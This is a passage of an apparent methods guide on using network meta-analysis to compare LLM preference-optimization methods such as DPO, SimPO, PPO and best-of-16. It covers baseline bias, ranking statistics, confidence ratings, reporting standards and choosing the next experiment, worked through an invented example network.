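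Poor testing can lower a baseline's score as much as poor training can. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published models under one standard setup and found that the gains from reinforcement learning were modest and far smaller than originally claimed. For several models with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains on the AIME 2024 maths exam were within the variation in the starting model's scores across random seeds. The exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a model's score could vary by up to 15 percentage points over 20 runs. They recommend averaging scores over at least ten runs.

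Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular reinforcement learning papers and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than its developers or standardized tests had. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested. But they compared scores from different test setups, and a better setup might have raised the trained models' scores too. Their findings are a good reason to doubt the reported gains, but not enough to conclude that the methods fail.

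### Two recent papers on preference optimization

*ξ-DPO*, from May 2026, proposes a variant of SimPO with one hyperparameter instead of two. The table gives the paper's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, with the leads in log odds.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO | SimPO over DPO | ξ-DPO over SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.2 | 43.8 | 47.1 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, data ranked by a stronger reward model | 51.9 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
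| Mistral-Instruct | 20.3 | 30.2 | 33.2 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 70.4 | 72.4 | 75.4 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

ξ-DPO beat SimPO in all four settings, and SimPO was not short of tuning. The listed searches cover 24 combinations for SimPO, three values for DPO and two for ξ-DPO. However, each lead over SimPO is less than two standard errors if the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, and that leaves out variation between training runs. The choice between ξ-DPO's two values also mattered. On Mistral-Instruct, the other value gave a score of 29.3, below SimPO's. The paper bases the choice on how strong a reward model ranked the data, which is a fair rule if the authors settled on it before seeing the scores.

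It is unclear whether the baselines in the ξ-DPO paper were retrained. One rival method has no scores at all on a second chat benchmark, and most of the Gemma baselines lack them too, which would be expected if the numbers came from an earlier paper. If they did, ξ-DPO's lead over SimPO should not be included in the network. The authors ran SimPO with its original settings on a new task, writing database queries, and ξ-DPO led by only 0.3 points.

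*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) is less favourable to DPO's successors. The researchers used DPO and four variants, including IPO, KTO and ORPO, to train models to write Amazon reviews in the style of particular users. They scored each review's overlap with the user's real one, using ROUGE and METEOR. DPO came first on ROUGE-1 and METEOR in both tasks, and KTO was slightly ahead on ROUGE-L. None of the five methods was their own, so they had less reason to favour one, although they were building on DPO. They report no separate tuning for the variants. IPO scored 0.16 on ROUGE-1 in one task, compared with 0.37 for DPO, which suggests that its settings were poor.

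The paper's main experiment tests the authors' own method of choosing preference pairs. This method picks pairs by their ROUGE scores, which are also a test measure, while the rival methods choose pairs without them. The authors also left out one rival's per-user training because of its cost. Their best version beat the strongest baseline on ROUGE-1 by 7% to 17% on three tasks. When they added per-user training to all the methods, the lead on the same tasks fell to 4%. The paper therefore offers fairly neutral evidence about DPO and its variants, but weaker evidence about its own method.

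### How the errors combine

Bias accumulates along a chain of comparisons if each paper overstates the gain from the method it introduces. On Llama-3-Instruct, Meng and colleagues put SimPO 0.18 ahead of DPO, and *ξ-DPO* puts its method 0.13 ahead of SimPO. Adding the two gives ξ-DPO a lead of 0.31 over DPO. If each team overstated its own gain by 0.10, the true lead is 0.11, and almost two-thirds of the estimated lead is bias. Four such links would add 0.40 of bias, which testing on more prompts would not reduce.

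When two new methods are each tested against the same baseline, subtracting one published gain from the other cancels only the bias that both teams share. Suppose B truly beats A by 0.20 and C truly beats A by 0.30. If both teams overstate their gains by 0.10, they publish 0.30 and 0.40, and subtraction gives the correct difference of 0.10. If B's team overstates by 0.05 and C's by 0.15, subtraction gives 0.20 instead of 0.10.

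Similarly, two mixed-policy methods tested against the same faulty SFT baseline can still be compared through it, but comparing either with a method tested against a working SFT baseline adds an error of about 0.23.

A consistency test detects only part of the problem. If the study that introduced C also compared it with A, that direct estimate would be too high by 0.10, and the indirect estimate through B would be too high by 0.20. The test would measure only the 0.10 difference between them, which is a third of the standard error in the invented network.

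### A form for rating each comparison

Medical reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias before pooling results. As Ades and colleagues recount, a 1995 study found that trials with poor safeguards, such as those without blinding, tended to exaggerate treatment effects.

Machine learning has an early model for such a form in the short question sheet that Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) applied to 121 papers from a leading 2017 conference. Only 55% of the papers compared their method with a state-of-the-art baseline, and 3% tested the difference formally. Alignment papers now often include many baselines, so a form for them should include a question about how good the baselines are.

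| Question | Low risk | Example of high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did every method get an equal search for settings? | Same number of trials, final scores from new seeds | SFT in the SRFT paper, with a very low learning rate |
| Does the baseline match results from other software? | Yes, within normal variation | SFT with the DeepSpeed bug |
| Did the authors run every arm? | Yes | Prefix-RFT, with copied SFT scores |
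| Did they run each rival as its inventors intended? | Yes | A rival without its training for each user, in Jin and colleagues |
| Is the test measure separate from the training signal? | Yes | ROUGE in both roles, in the same paper |
| Did they repeat tests on small benchmarks? | Ten or more runs | One run on 30 problems |
| Did they report every benchmark they tried? | Published plan or complete logs | Often impossible to tell |

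Analysts should fill in the form for each comparison, because a paper's comparison of its own method with a baseline can be biased even if its comparison of two baselines is not. They can then refit the network without the comparisons at high risk of bias. They should also record the software and its version, since the DeepSpeed bug can affect TRL and Llama-Factory, which researchers also use for DPO.

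### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its standard error. Imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the precise ones, in the shape of an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, one side of the funnel is sparse.

Studies in a network estimate different effects, so the comparison-adjusted version subtracts from each result the pooled effect for its own comparison. The analyst lists the methods from oldest to newest, so that results favouring the newer method all fall on the same side. In netmeta, the command is:

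```r
funnel(fit, order = c("SFT", "PPO", "Bo16", "DPO"))
```

In the invented network, the two DPO studies lie 0.15 to either side of the centre. The other three lie on it because each is the only study of its comparison, so they provide no information about missing results.

The plot is also less useful for alignment studies that use the same benchmark, because their standard errors are similar and their points form a band instead of a funnel. The standard errors differ more if they include variation between runs and the studies used different numbers of seeds. The plot also can't show a bias that every study of a comparison shares. If all of them overstate the new method's gain by 0.10, the pooled effect is also 0.10 too high, and subtracting it from each study's estimate hides the bias.

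### A term for an author's own method

Analysts can instead put the bias into the model. Ades and colleagues describe a model in which a trial at low risk of bias estimates the true effect and a trial at high risk estimates the effect plus a bias, which varies around an average. Medical statisticians have used it for optimism about new drugs and for trials paid for by a drug's maker, both of which resemble researchers testing their own method. A simple version for alignment is

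yᵢ = d(C) − d(B) + b·[own(C) − own(B)] + uᵢ + εᵢ

where own(C) is 1 if the study's authors proposed C and 0 otherwise, and b is the average amount by which authors overstate their own method.

The Llama-3-Instruct results can illustrate this, if we assume that the *ξ-DPO* team ran every arm. With DPO as the reference, the design matrix gets one extra column:

```
                                    SimPO   ξ-DPO   own   effect
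SimPO over DPO, SimPO's authors       1       0      1     0.18
SimPO over DPO, ξ-DPO's authors       1       0      0     0.15
ξ-DPO over SimPO, ξ-DPO's authors    -1       1      1     0.13
```

The two estimates of SimPO over DPO differ by 0.03, so b is 0.03. ξ-DPO's corrected lead over DPO is 0.15 + 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.25, compared with 0.28 in its own paper.

The calculation works only because SimPO is also a baseline in a study by other researchers that includes DPO. Without the middle row, the model would fit just as well if b were 0.10 higher, SimPO's effect 0.10 lower and ξ-DPO's 0.20 lower. A method that appears only in its inventors' papers therefore needs a value of b estimated from other methods.

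The estimate of b is also imprecise. If each lead has a standard error of about 0.07 and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for b runs from −0.17 to 0.23. That interval includes zero, which would mean no bias, and values larger than SimPO's reported lead.

Researchers who did not invent a method aren't necessarily neutral about it. On Mistral-Instruct, *ξ-DPO* reports a 9.9-point lead for SimPO over DPO, while the largest lead reported in the SimPO paper was 6.4 points. *ξ-DPO* extends SimPO, which gives its team some reason to show SimPO in a good light, and SimPO had eight times as many settings to choose from as DPO. Pang and colleagues' tests can't separate out this kind of bias because the tested models were trained by SimPO's developers.

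A better estimate would pool many methods. SimPO, KTO, ORPO and IPO all appear as baselines in later papers, so an analyst could compare each method's gain in its original paper with its gain elsewhere. Medical researchers have estimated distributions of bias in this way from large collections of trials, and analysts use those distributions as priors.

### When authors choose their opponents

Cochrane's guidance seems to conflict with the view of Ades and colleagues on whether the choice of comparators can bias a network. In the Cochrane chapter, Chaimani and colleagues require that when a method is missing from a study, the reason be unrelated to the method's effect. Authors who avoid strong baselines appear to violate this requirement. Ades and colleagues reply that drug companies have never chosen comparators at random, and that a network's shape cannot itself cause bias but only determines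 how far a biased result spreads.

Suppose C's developers know that B is better than C, so they test C only against A. They find that C beats A by 0.30, and B's developers find that B beats A by 0.50. If both results are accurate, the network estimate puts C 0.20 behind B, the comparison C's developers wanted to avoid. Ades and colleagues are right about this case, because a strict reading of the Cochrane rule would reject a sound estimate.

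The result changes if the authors choose which baselines to report after seeing the scores. Suppose B and C are equally good on average, but C's lead over B varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.20. C's authors always test both A and B, and drop B from the paper whenever B scores higher than C. The published comparisons of C with B then show an average lead of 0.16 for C. This biases the direct estimate, but the indirect estimate through A is still correct on average because C's authors publish every comparison with A.

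The Cochrane rule identifies this problem, because B is missing where it did well. Ades and colleagues would call it selective reporting rather than a fault in the network's shape, but they also tell analysts to check that absent treatments are missing at random. Their position also depends on the studies having comparable settings. If C's developers choose a base model on which A does unusually badly, C's lead over A will be larger than it would be in the other studies' settings, even if they report every score.

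The network diagram looks the same whether researchers chose their baselines before or after seeing the results. An analyst has to look for other evidence, such as a plan published in advance, training logs that include unreported methods, or a fixed set of baselines that every paper in the area uses.

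## Reporting the result and choosing the next experiment

Even a network of four methods yields six pairwise comparisons, and some rest on much more evidence than others. Naming only the winner hides these differences, so a report should begin with the structure of the evidence and the full set of estimates.

### The network and its estimates

A network diagram shows which pairs of methods have direct evidence. This is the invented network, with the number of studies on each line:

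```
best-of-16 ---1--- SFT ---2--- DPO
                     \         /
                      1       1
                       \     /
                         PPO
```

Chaimani and colleagues suggest using line thickness in a network diagram to show the number of studies or the average of a possible effect modifier, such as model size, and colour to mark studies with design flaws. Large multi-arm studies make these diagrams unreadable, since a single eleven-arm experiment adds 55 lines. A table with a row for each design and a column for each method is then clearer.

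The next item is a table of every pairwise effect, often called a league table. These are the random-effects results for the example in log odds, treating τ = 0.15 as known:

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Direct studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over SFT | 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.27 to 1.07 | 2 |
| PPO over SFT | 0.84 | 0.46 to 1.21 | 0.36 to 1.31 | 1 |
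| Best-of-16 over SFT | 0.70 | 0.28 to 1.12 | 0.19 to 1.21 | 1 |
| PPO over DPO | 0.16 | −0.21 to 0.54 | −0.31 to 0.64 | 1 |
| Best-of-16 over DPO | 0.03 | −0.47 to 0.52 | −0.55 to 0.60 | 0 |
| PPO over best-of-16 | 0.14 | −0.42 to 0.69 | −0.49 to 0.77 | 0 |

PPO, DPO and best-of-16 all clearly beat SFT, but none of the three clearly beats another. For a developer whose SFT model scores 20%, the predicted score is 37% with PPO and 33% with either DPO or best-of-16.

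### Rankings

Software calculates ranking probabilities by drawing thousands of sets of effects from the estimates' joint distribution and ranking the methods in each draw. The example gives:

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | SUCRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0% | 83% |
| Best-of-16 | 28% | 29% | 43% | 0% | 62% |
| DPO | 11% | 43% | 46% | 0% | 55% |
| SFT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

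SUCRA, the surface under the cumulative ranking curve, averages the probabilities of finishing in the top one, the top two, and so on, leaving out the last place. For PPO these are 60%, 88% and 100%, which average 83%. SUCRA also equals a method's average probability of beating each of the others. In netmeta, these commands draw the network, print the league table and calculate a close equivalent of SUCRA called the P-score:

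```r
netgraph(fit_re)
netleague(fit_re)
netrank(fit_re, small.values = "undesirable")
```

Best-of-16 is more than twice as likely as DPO to rank first, although their estimates differ by only 0.03. This is because best-of-16 has the larger standard error, so its effect could easily be very high or very low. In an extreme hypothetical case, five well-studied methods each have an estimated effect of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.10, and a sixth has the same estimate with a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent, the sixth method has a 45% probability of being best and a 45% probability of being worst, while each of the others has an 11% probability of being best. Even with an estimate of 0.60, the sixth would have a 41% probability of being best, still the highest of the six.

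The same thing happens in Chaimani and colleagues' example of treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding. The hormonal coil Mirena is more likely than the newer surgical techniques to be the best treatment (4% versus 1%), but also more likely to be the worst (37% versus 7%). Chaimani and colleagues warn that relying on the probability of being best alone is misleading.

SUCRA treats the six methods more fairly, giving each 50% when all six have the same estimate. But it doesn't measure how large the differences between methods are. For example, Best-of-16 leads DPO by 62% to 55% in SUCRA, but by less than one percentage point in predicted score. SUCRA also pulls poorly studied methods towards the middle of the ranking, which makes a bad one look better than it is.

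Rankings are therefore best shown beside the effects, and choosing a method requires neither measure. In the simplest case Ades and colleagues describe, a decision-maker picks the treatment with the highest expected value on a criterion chosen beforehand, which may include costs. In the example, that treatment is PPO if only quality counts. A developer who also counts the cost of tuning PPO, or of generating 16 responses to every query, may choose DPO.

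### Rating confidence in each estimate

Confidence intervals don't account for the risk that the studies were biased or too dissimilar to link. *CINeMA* (Nikolakopoulou, Higgins and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for judging these problems one comparison at a time. It covers six domains: bias within studies, reporting bias, indirectness (how well the studies match the question), imprecision, heterogeneity and incoherence (also called inconsistency). According to *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, analysts record no concerns, some concerns or major concerns in each domain, then summarize these ratings as high, moderate, low or very low confidence. A free web application, also called CINeMA, does the calculations.

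To assess bias within studies, CINeMA uses the percentage that each study contributes to an estimate. One way to get these percentages is to divide the weight of each route through the network equally among its comparisons. For best-of-16 over DPO, the route through SFT has 85% of the weight and the longer route through SFT and PPO has 15%. Study 5, the only study of best-of-16, then contributes 47%, the two DPO studies together contribute 42%, and the two PPO studies contribute 5% each.

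Suppose that study 5 has a high risk of bias, scored 3, and the other studies have a low risk, scored 1. CINeMA lets analysts summarize the risk with the weighted average, the most common level or the highest level. Here the weighted average is 1.95, or moderate risk. The most common level is low, with 53% of the contributions, and the highest level is high. The same evidence can therefore be rated low, moderate or high risk, depending on which rule the analyst chooses.

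The highest level is the right one here because any error in study 5 passes to the estimate in full, so the study's 47% contribution understates the error's effect. An older approach by Puhan and colleagues, which Chaimani and colleagues also describe, would give the same result because it assigns an indirect comparison the lower of its two links' ratings.

Judging imprecision and heterogeneity requires a threshold for a difference that matters, such as 0.2 in log odds. The confidence interval for best-of-16 over DPO includes important advantages for either method, so imprecision is a major concern. For best-of-16 over SFT, the confidence interval lies entirely above 0.2 but the prediction interval extends down to 0.19, so heterogeneity between settings is a minor concern. For DPO over SFT, neither interval raises a concern. No study compares best-of-16 with DPO directly, so that comparison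 can't be tested for incoherence, and confidence in it should be low at best.

### How far a result must move to change the choice

Ades and colleagues recommend threshold analysis for checking how robust a recommendation is, with CINeMA as the alternative in clinical studies. Threshold analysis calculates how much a study's result would have to change before another method became the best choice. In the example PPO has the highest estimate, and these changes would displace it:

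| Study | Result | Smallest change that displaces PPO | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: DPO over SFT | 0.80 | −0.64 | Best-of-16 |
| 2: DPO over SFT | 0.50 | −0.64 | Best-of-16 |
| 3: PPO over SFT | 0.90 | −0.24 | Best-of-16 |
| 4: PPO over DPO | 0.10 | −0.28 | DPO |
| 5: Best-of-16 over SFT | 0.70 | +0.14 | Best-of-16 |

The choice hardly depends on either DPO study, because either study's result would have to change by 0.64, more than four standard errors, to alter it. A change of less than one standard error in Study 5's result would be enough.

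Analysts can also change several results together. If both PPO studies came from a team that favoured PPO and overstated its effect by the same amount, a bias of 0.14 would be enough to make best-of-16 the better choice. A bias that large is plausible, since picking the best of 20 training runs can by itself inflate a method's lead by 0.17. Threshold analysis doesn't estimate how likely such a bias is, but it shows which study to examine first.

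### Reporting standards

The current checklist for reporting a network meta-analysis is the 2015 extension of PRISMA, a widely used guideline for systematic reviews. Of its 32 items, 27 are adapted from the general guideline, and five are specific to networks and cover the network's geometry and checks for inconsistency. Under the *PRISMA-NMA Checklist*, authors should also state and justify any merging of treatments into one node, such as merging online and offline DPO in an alignment network.

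According to the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for systematic reviews*, a new version of the PRISMA guideline for network meta-analysis is planned for publication in 2026 and will take account of PRISMA's general revision of 2020. *Updating the PRISMA reporting guideline for network meta-analysis*, a review that prepares for the new version, lists the assessment of transitivity and the definition of nodes among the gaps to fill. Until the new version appears, an alignment synthesis should use the 2015 checklist and also report how transitivity was assessed and how nodes were defined.

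Good reporting doesn't guarantee a good analysis. *Methodological improvements are needed in network meta analyses of antidiabetic drugs* scored 185 analyses against the 32 items and found a median of 29.5. *Critical Analysis of Reporting Quality of Network Meta-Analyses in Periodontology and Implantology* also found high overall compliance, but only 53% of the analyses it reviewed reported a protocol or registration. Reporting one matters a great deal for alignment, where choices about nodes and outcomes can determine which method ranks first. Readers can use the risk-of-bias tool by Lunny and colleagues to judge the analysis itself.

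### Benchmarks that run many methods together

Some researchers avoid indirect comparison by training many methods under the same conditions. The largest such effort is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, which Spangher and colleagues at Google published in November 2025. They compared what they count as seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. They tested two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless answers, and two kinds of reward, a trained reward model and a rule-based score.

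Every algorithm started from the same model for each task and had the same compute budget for tuning, which covered three hyperparameters with about three values each. This removes most of the confounding between papers, including unequal tuning. These are the win rates over SFT for some of the methods, according to the larger of two judges:

| Method | Summarization | Helpful and harmless |
|---|---|---|
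| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

The paper names IPO, DPO, REINFORCE (an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO), GRPO and best-of-N as consistently the top performers, but the table only partly supports this. On the second task, IPO barely beat SFT and best-of-N tied for ninth place. The best-of-N entry is also a model trained to imitate best-of-N, not best-of-N applied at inference time.

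Each win rate comes from 200 prompts and has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The judge was only about 70% accurate. If its errors were random, even a perfect method would win about 70% of the time, so the leading scores are too close to that maximum to rank.

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) held the model family and the preference data fixed and varied the starting point. They trained Mistral-7B from three starting points: an SFT model, a pretrained model with no SFT, and an instruction-tuned model. They used DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, which combines a preference loss with the SFT loss and needs no reference model. Without SFT, DPO and IPO scored below the SFT model on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 160 questions, whereas KTO and CPO roughly matched it. The starting point therefore changes the effect of a method, and by different amounts for different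 methods.

The paper concludes that KTO consistently outperformed the other methods from all three starting points. Its figures contradict this for the instruction-tuned model, where IPO scored 7.60 on MT-Bench while KTO and DPO both scored 7.51. DPO scored highest on truthfulness and CPO on maths.

Janiak and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing comparison in the invented network, because they tested both DPO and true best-of-16. They started from one LLaMA-7B SFT model and also trained it with PPO, KTO and ORPO. PPO and best-of-16 used the same reward model, so they differ only in how they use it. The researchers used a larger Llama model to judge the responses for factuality, safety, conciseness and proactivity (whether a refusal comes with useful guidance), and measured diversity separately.

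No method was best on everything. On one set of harmful prompts that differed from the training data, the SFT model gave unsafe answers 91% of the time, best-of-16 74%, KTO 34%, and DPO and PPO 2% each. Best-of-16 can only choose among responses that the SFT model produces. If each of 16 responses had an independent 91% chance of being unsafe, all 16 would be unsafe for only about 23% of prompts. The observed rate of 74% means that responses to the same prompt tend to be unsafe together, that the reward model often ranks an unsafe response above a safe one, or both. At a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes the 16 responses much more alike, best-of-16 was unsafe 88% of the time, so the definition of a best-of-N node should include the temperature.

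The study's main weakness is that the SFT model was not trained on the safety data used for the other methods. Safety comparisons with SFT therefore reflect differences in training data as well as method, although comparisons among the other methods are fairer. Extraction also needs care because two appendix tables disagree about PPO's conciseness at low temperature on familiar prompts. One gives a score of 0.64, and the other gives an error rate of 0.69, which implies a score of 0.31. The paper's finding that PPO best balances brevity and proactivity depends on which value is correct.

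### Where the benchmarks disagree

DPO and KTO are the only two preference methods in all three studies. The effect of KTO over DPO varies widely:

| Study and outcome | KTO over DPO (log odds) |
|---|---|
| *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, summarization | −0.52 |
| *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, helpful and harmless | −0.44 |
| Saeidi and colleagues, maths (GSM8K), instruction-tuned start | +0.20 |
| Saeidi and colleagues, truthfulness, instruction-tuned start | −0.06 |
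| Janiak and colleagues, factuality on AlpacaEval prompts | +0.03 |
| Janiak and colleagues, safety on BeaverTails prompts | −1.18 |

Some of this variation reflects different outcomes, since the largest gap is on safety and the smallest are on facts. Some probably reflects different methods that share a name, because *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* uses an online version of DPO. Readers who apply one benchmark's ranking elsewhere therefore assume that the effects carry over.

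These studies can enter a network as large multi-arm studies, provided the outcomes match and the arms go into the right nodes. They are especially valuable because they connect methods that few papers test together. None of the teams appears to be promoting its own method, so the studies also help estimate how much inventors overstate their results.

Analysts can alternatively leave a benchmark out at first and use it to check the network's predictions. In the example, a new study comparing best-of-16 with DPO, with a standard error of 0.15, should give a result that differs from the estimate by the combined uncertainty of the network, the new setting and the new measurement:

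√(0.253² + 0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.330

The network therefore predicts a result between −0.62 and 0.67. This is a weak check, because most plausible results would fall in that range. The check is more informative with many held-out comparisons, because analysts can then count how often the results fall inside their 95% intervals. After the check, they should add the benchmark to the network, because it is the best evidence available.

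### Choosing the next experiment

The network model can also show which new study would reduce the uncertainty most, before anyone runs it. Let V be the variance of the estimate of interest. A new study of some pair of methods lowers V by

C²/(W + s)

where W is the current variance of the estimate for that pair, C is the covariance between the two estimates, and s is the new study's variance, including τ². With a standard error of 0.15 and τ = 0.15, s is 0.045. For best-of-16 over DPO, the options compare as follows:

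| New study | Standard error of best-of-16 over DPO |
|---|---|
| None | 0.253 |
| Best-of-16 against DPO | 0.163 |
| Best-of-16 against SFT | 0.204 |
| DPO against SFT | 0.242 |
| PPO against DPO | 0.251 |

Researchers publish comparisons of DPO against SFT most often, and another one would add almost nothing here. The direct study is the most informative, but repeating best-of-16 against SFT could be better value because it requires no new training of the language model if a suitable SFT model and reward model exist. Five such repeats in different settings would also reduce the standard error to 0.163, so repeating is the better choice only if each repeat costs less than a fifth as much as the direct study.

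Running a direct study in a new setting is more useful than adding prompts to the benchmark. Even if the direct study used so many prompts that its sampling error vanished, the standard error would fall only to 0.129. Two ordinary direct studies in different settings would also reduce it to 0.129.

A more precise estimate helps a developer choose between methods only if it could change the choice. If a developer picks best-of-16 over DPO now because its estimate is slightly higher, the uncertainty means that choice loses an average of 0.088 in log odds compared with always knowing the better method. Running a study that compares the two directly before choosing would recover an average of 0.065 of that loss. Repeating the comparison of best-of-16 with SFT would recover 0.047, and repeating the comparison of DPO with SFT would recover 0.018. For scores near 33%, the direct study would raise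 the expected score by about 1.4 percentage points. Health economists call this expected gain the value of information, and a developer can weigh it against the cost of the study.

That price is often low. A clinical trial can take years and cost millions of dollars, whereas the runs in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* averaged about 9 TPU-hours each, for models with 2 billion parameters. Li's runs on small models averaged about $3 each. Tuning multiplies the cost, since a grid search over three values for each of three hyperparameters takes 27 runs. Larger models also cost far more. But for small open models, a direct comparison will often cost less than the staff time needed to assemble a network carefully.

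The direct study should also include an SFT arm. DPO training normally starts from an SFT model, so the model already exists and only needs to be evaluated. Adding the arm would barely improve the estimate of best-of-16 over DPO, lowering its standard error from 0.163 to 0.161. It would improve the estimate of best-of-16 over SFT more, with a standard error of 0.143 with the arm and 0.163 without it. It would also make the study easier to link with others.

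### What papers should release

Researchers can make later syntheses much more reliable with little extra work. The most useful step is to include a shared baseline arm, ideally both a public SFT checkpoint and standard offline DPO trained from it. A paper that compares a new method only with other recent variants may be connected to the network through a single comparison, or not at all.

Papers should also report the tuning budget for every arm, including the settings tried, the number of runs and the rule for choosing the final settings. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* lists its search ranges and its best settings. Janiak and colleagues list their final settings, but for PPO they describe tuning only the KL penalty, so a reader can't tell whether a wider search would have changed PPO's rank.

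Training each arm with several seeds and reporting a score for each seed lets analysts separate the effect of the method from chance variation in training. Janiak and colleagues' confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they omit this variation. If money is short, three seeds each for the new method and the main baseline are more useful than one seed each for several extra baselines.

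Checkpoints let others test the same models on new prompts, which matters when a benchmark is no longer useful or a developer cares about a different outcome. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and a LoRA adapter takes up far less.

Per-prompt outputs are even easier to share. At 2,000 characters per response, a model's answers to all 805 AlpacaEval prompts fit in less than 2 megabytes. With the response and score for every prompt, an analyst can calculate the paired standard error for any two arms, rescore the responses with a new judge if the original is retired, correct for response length, and test whether an effect depends on the kind of prompt.
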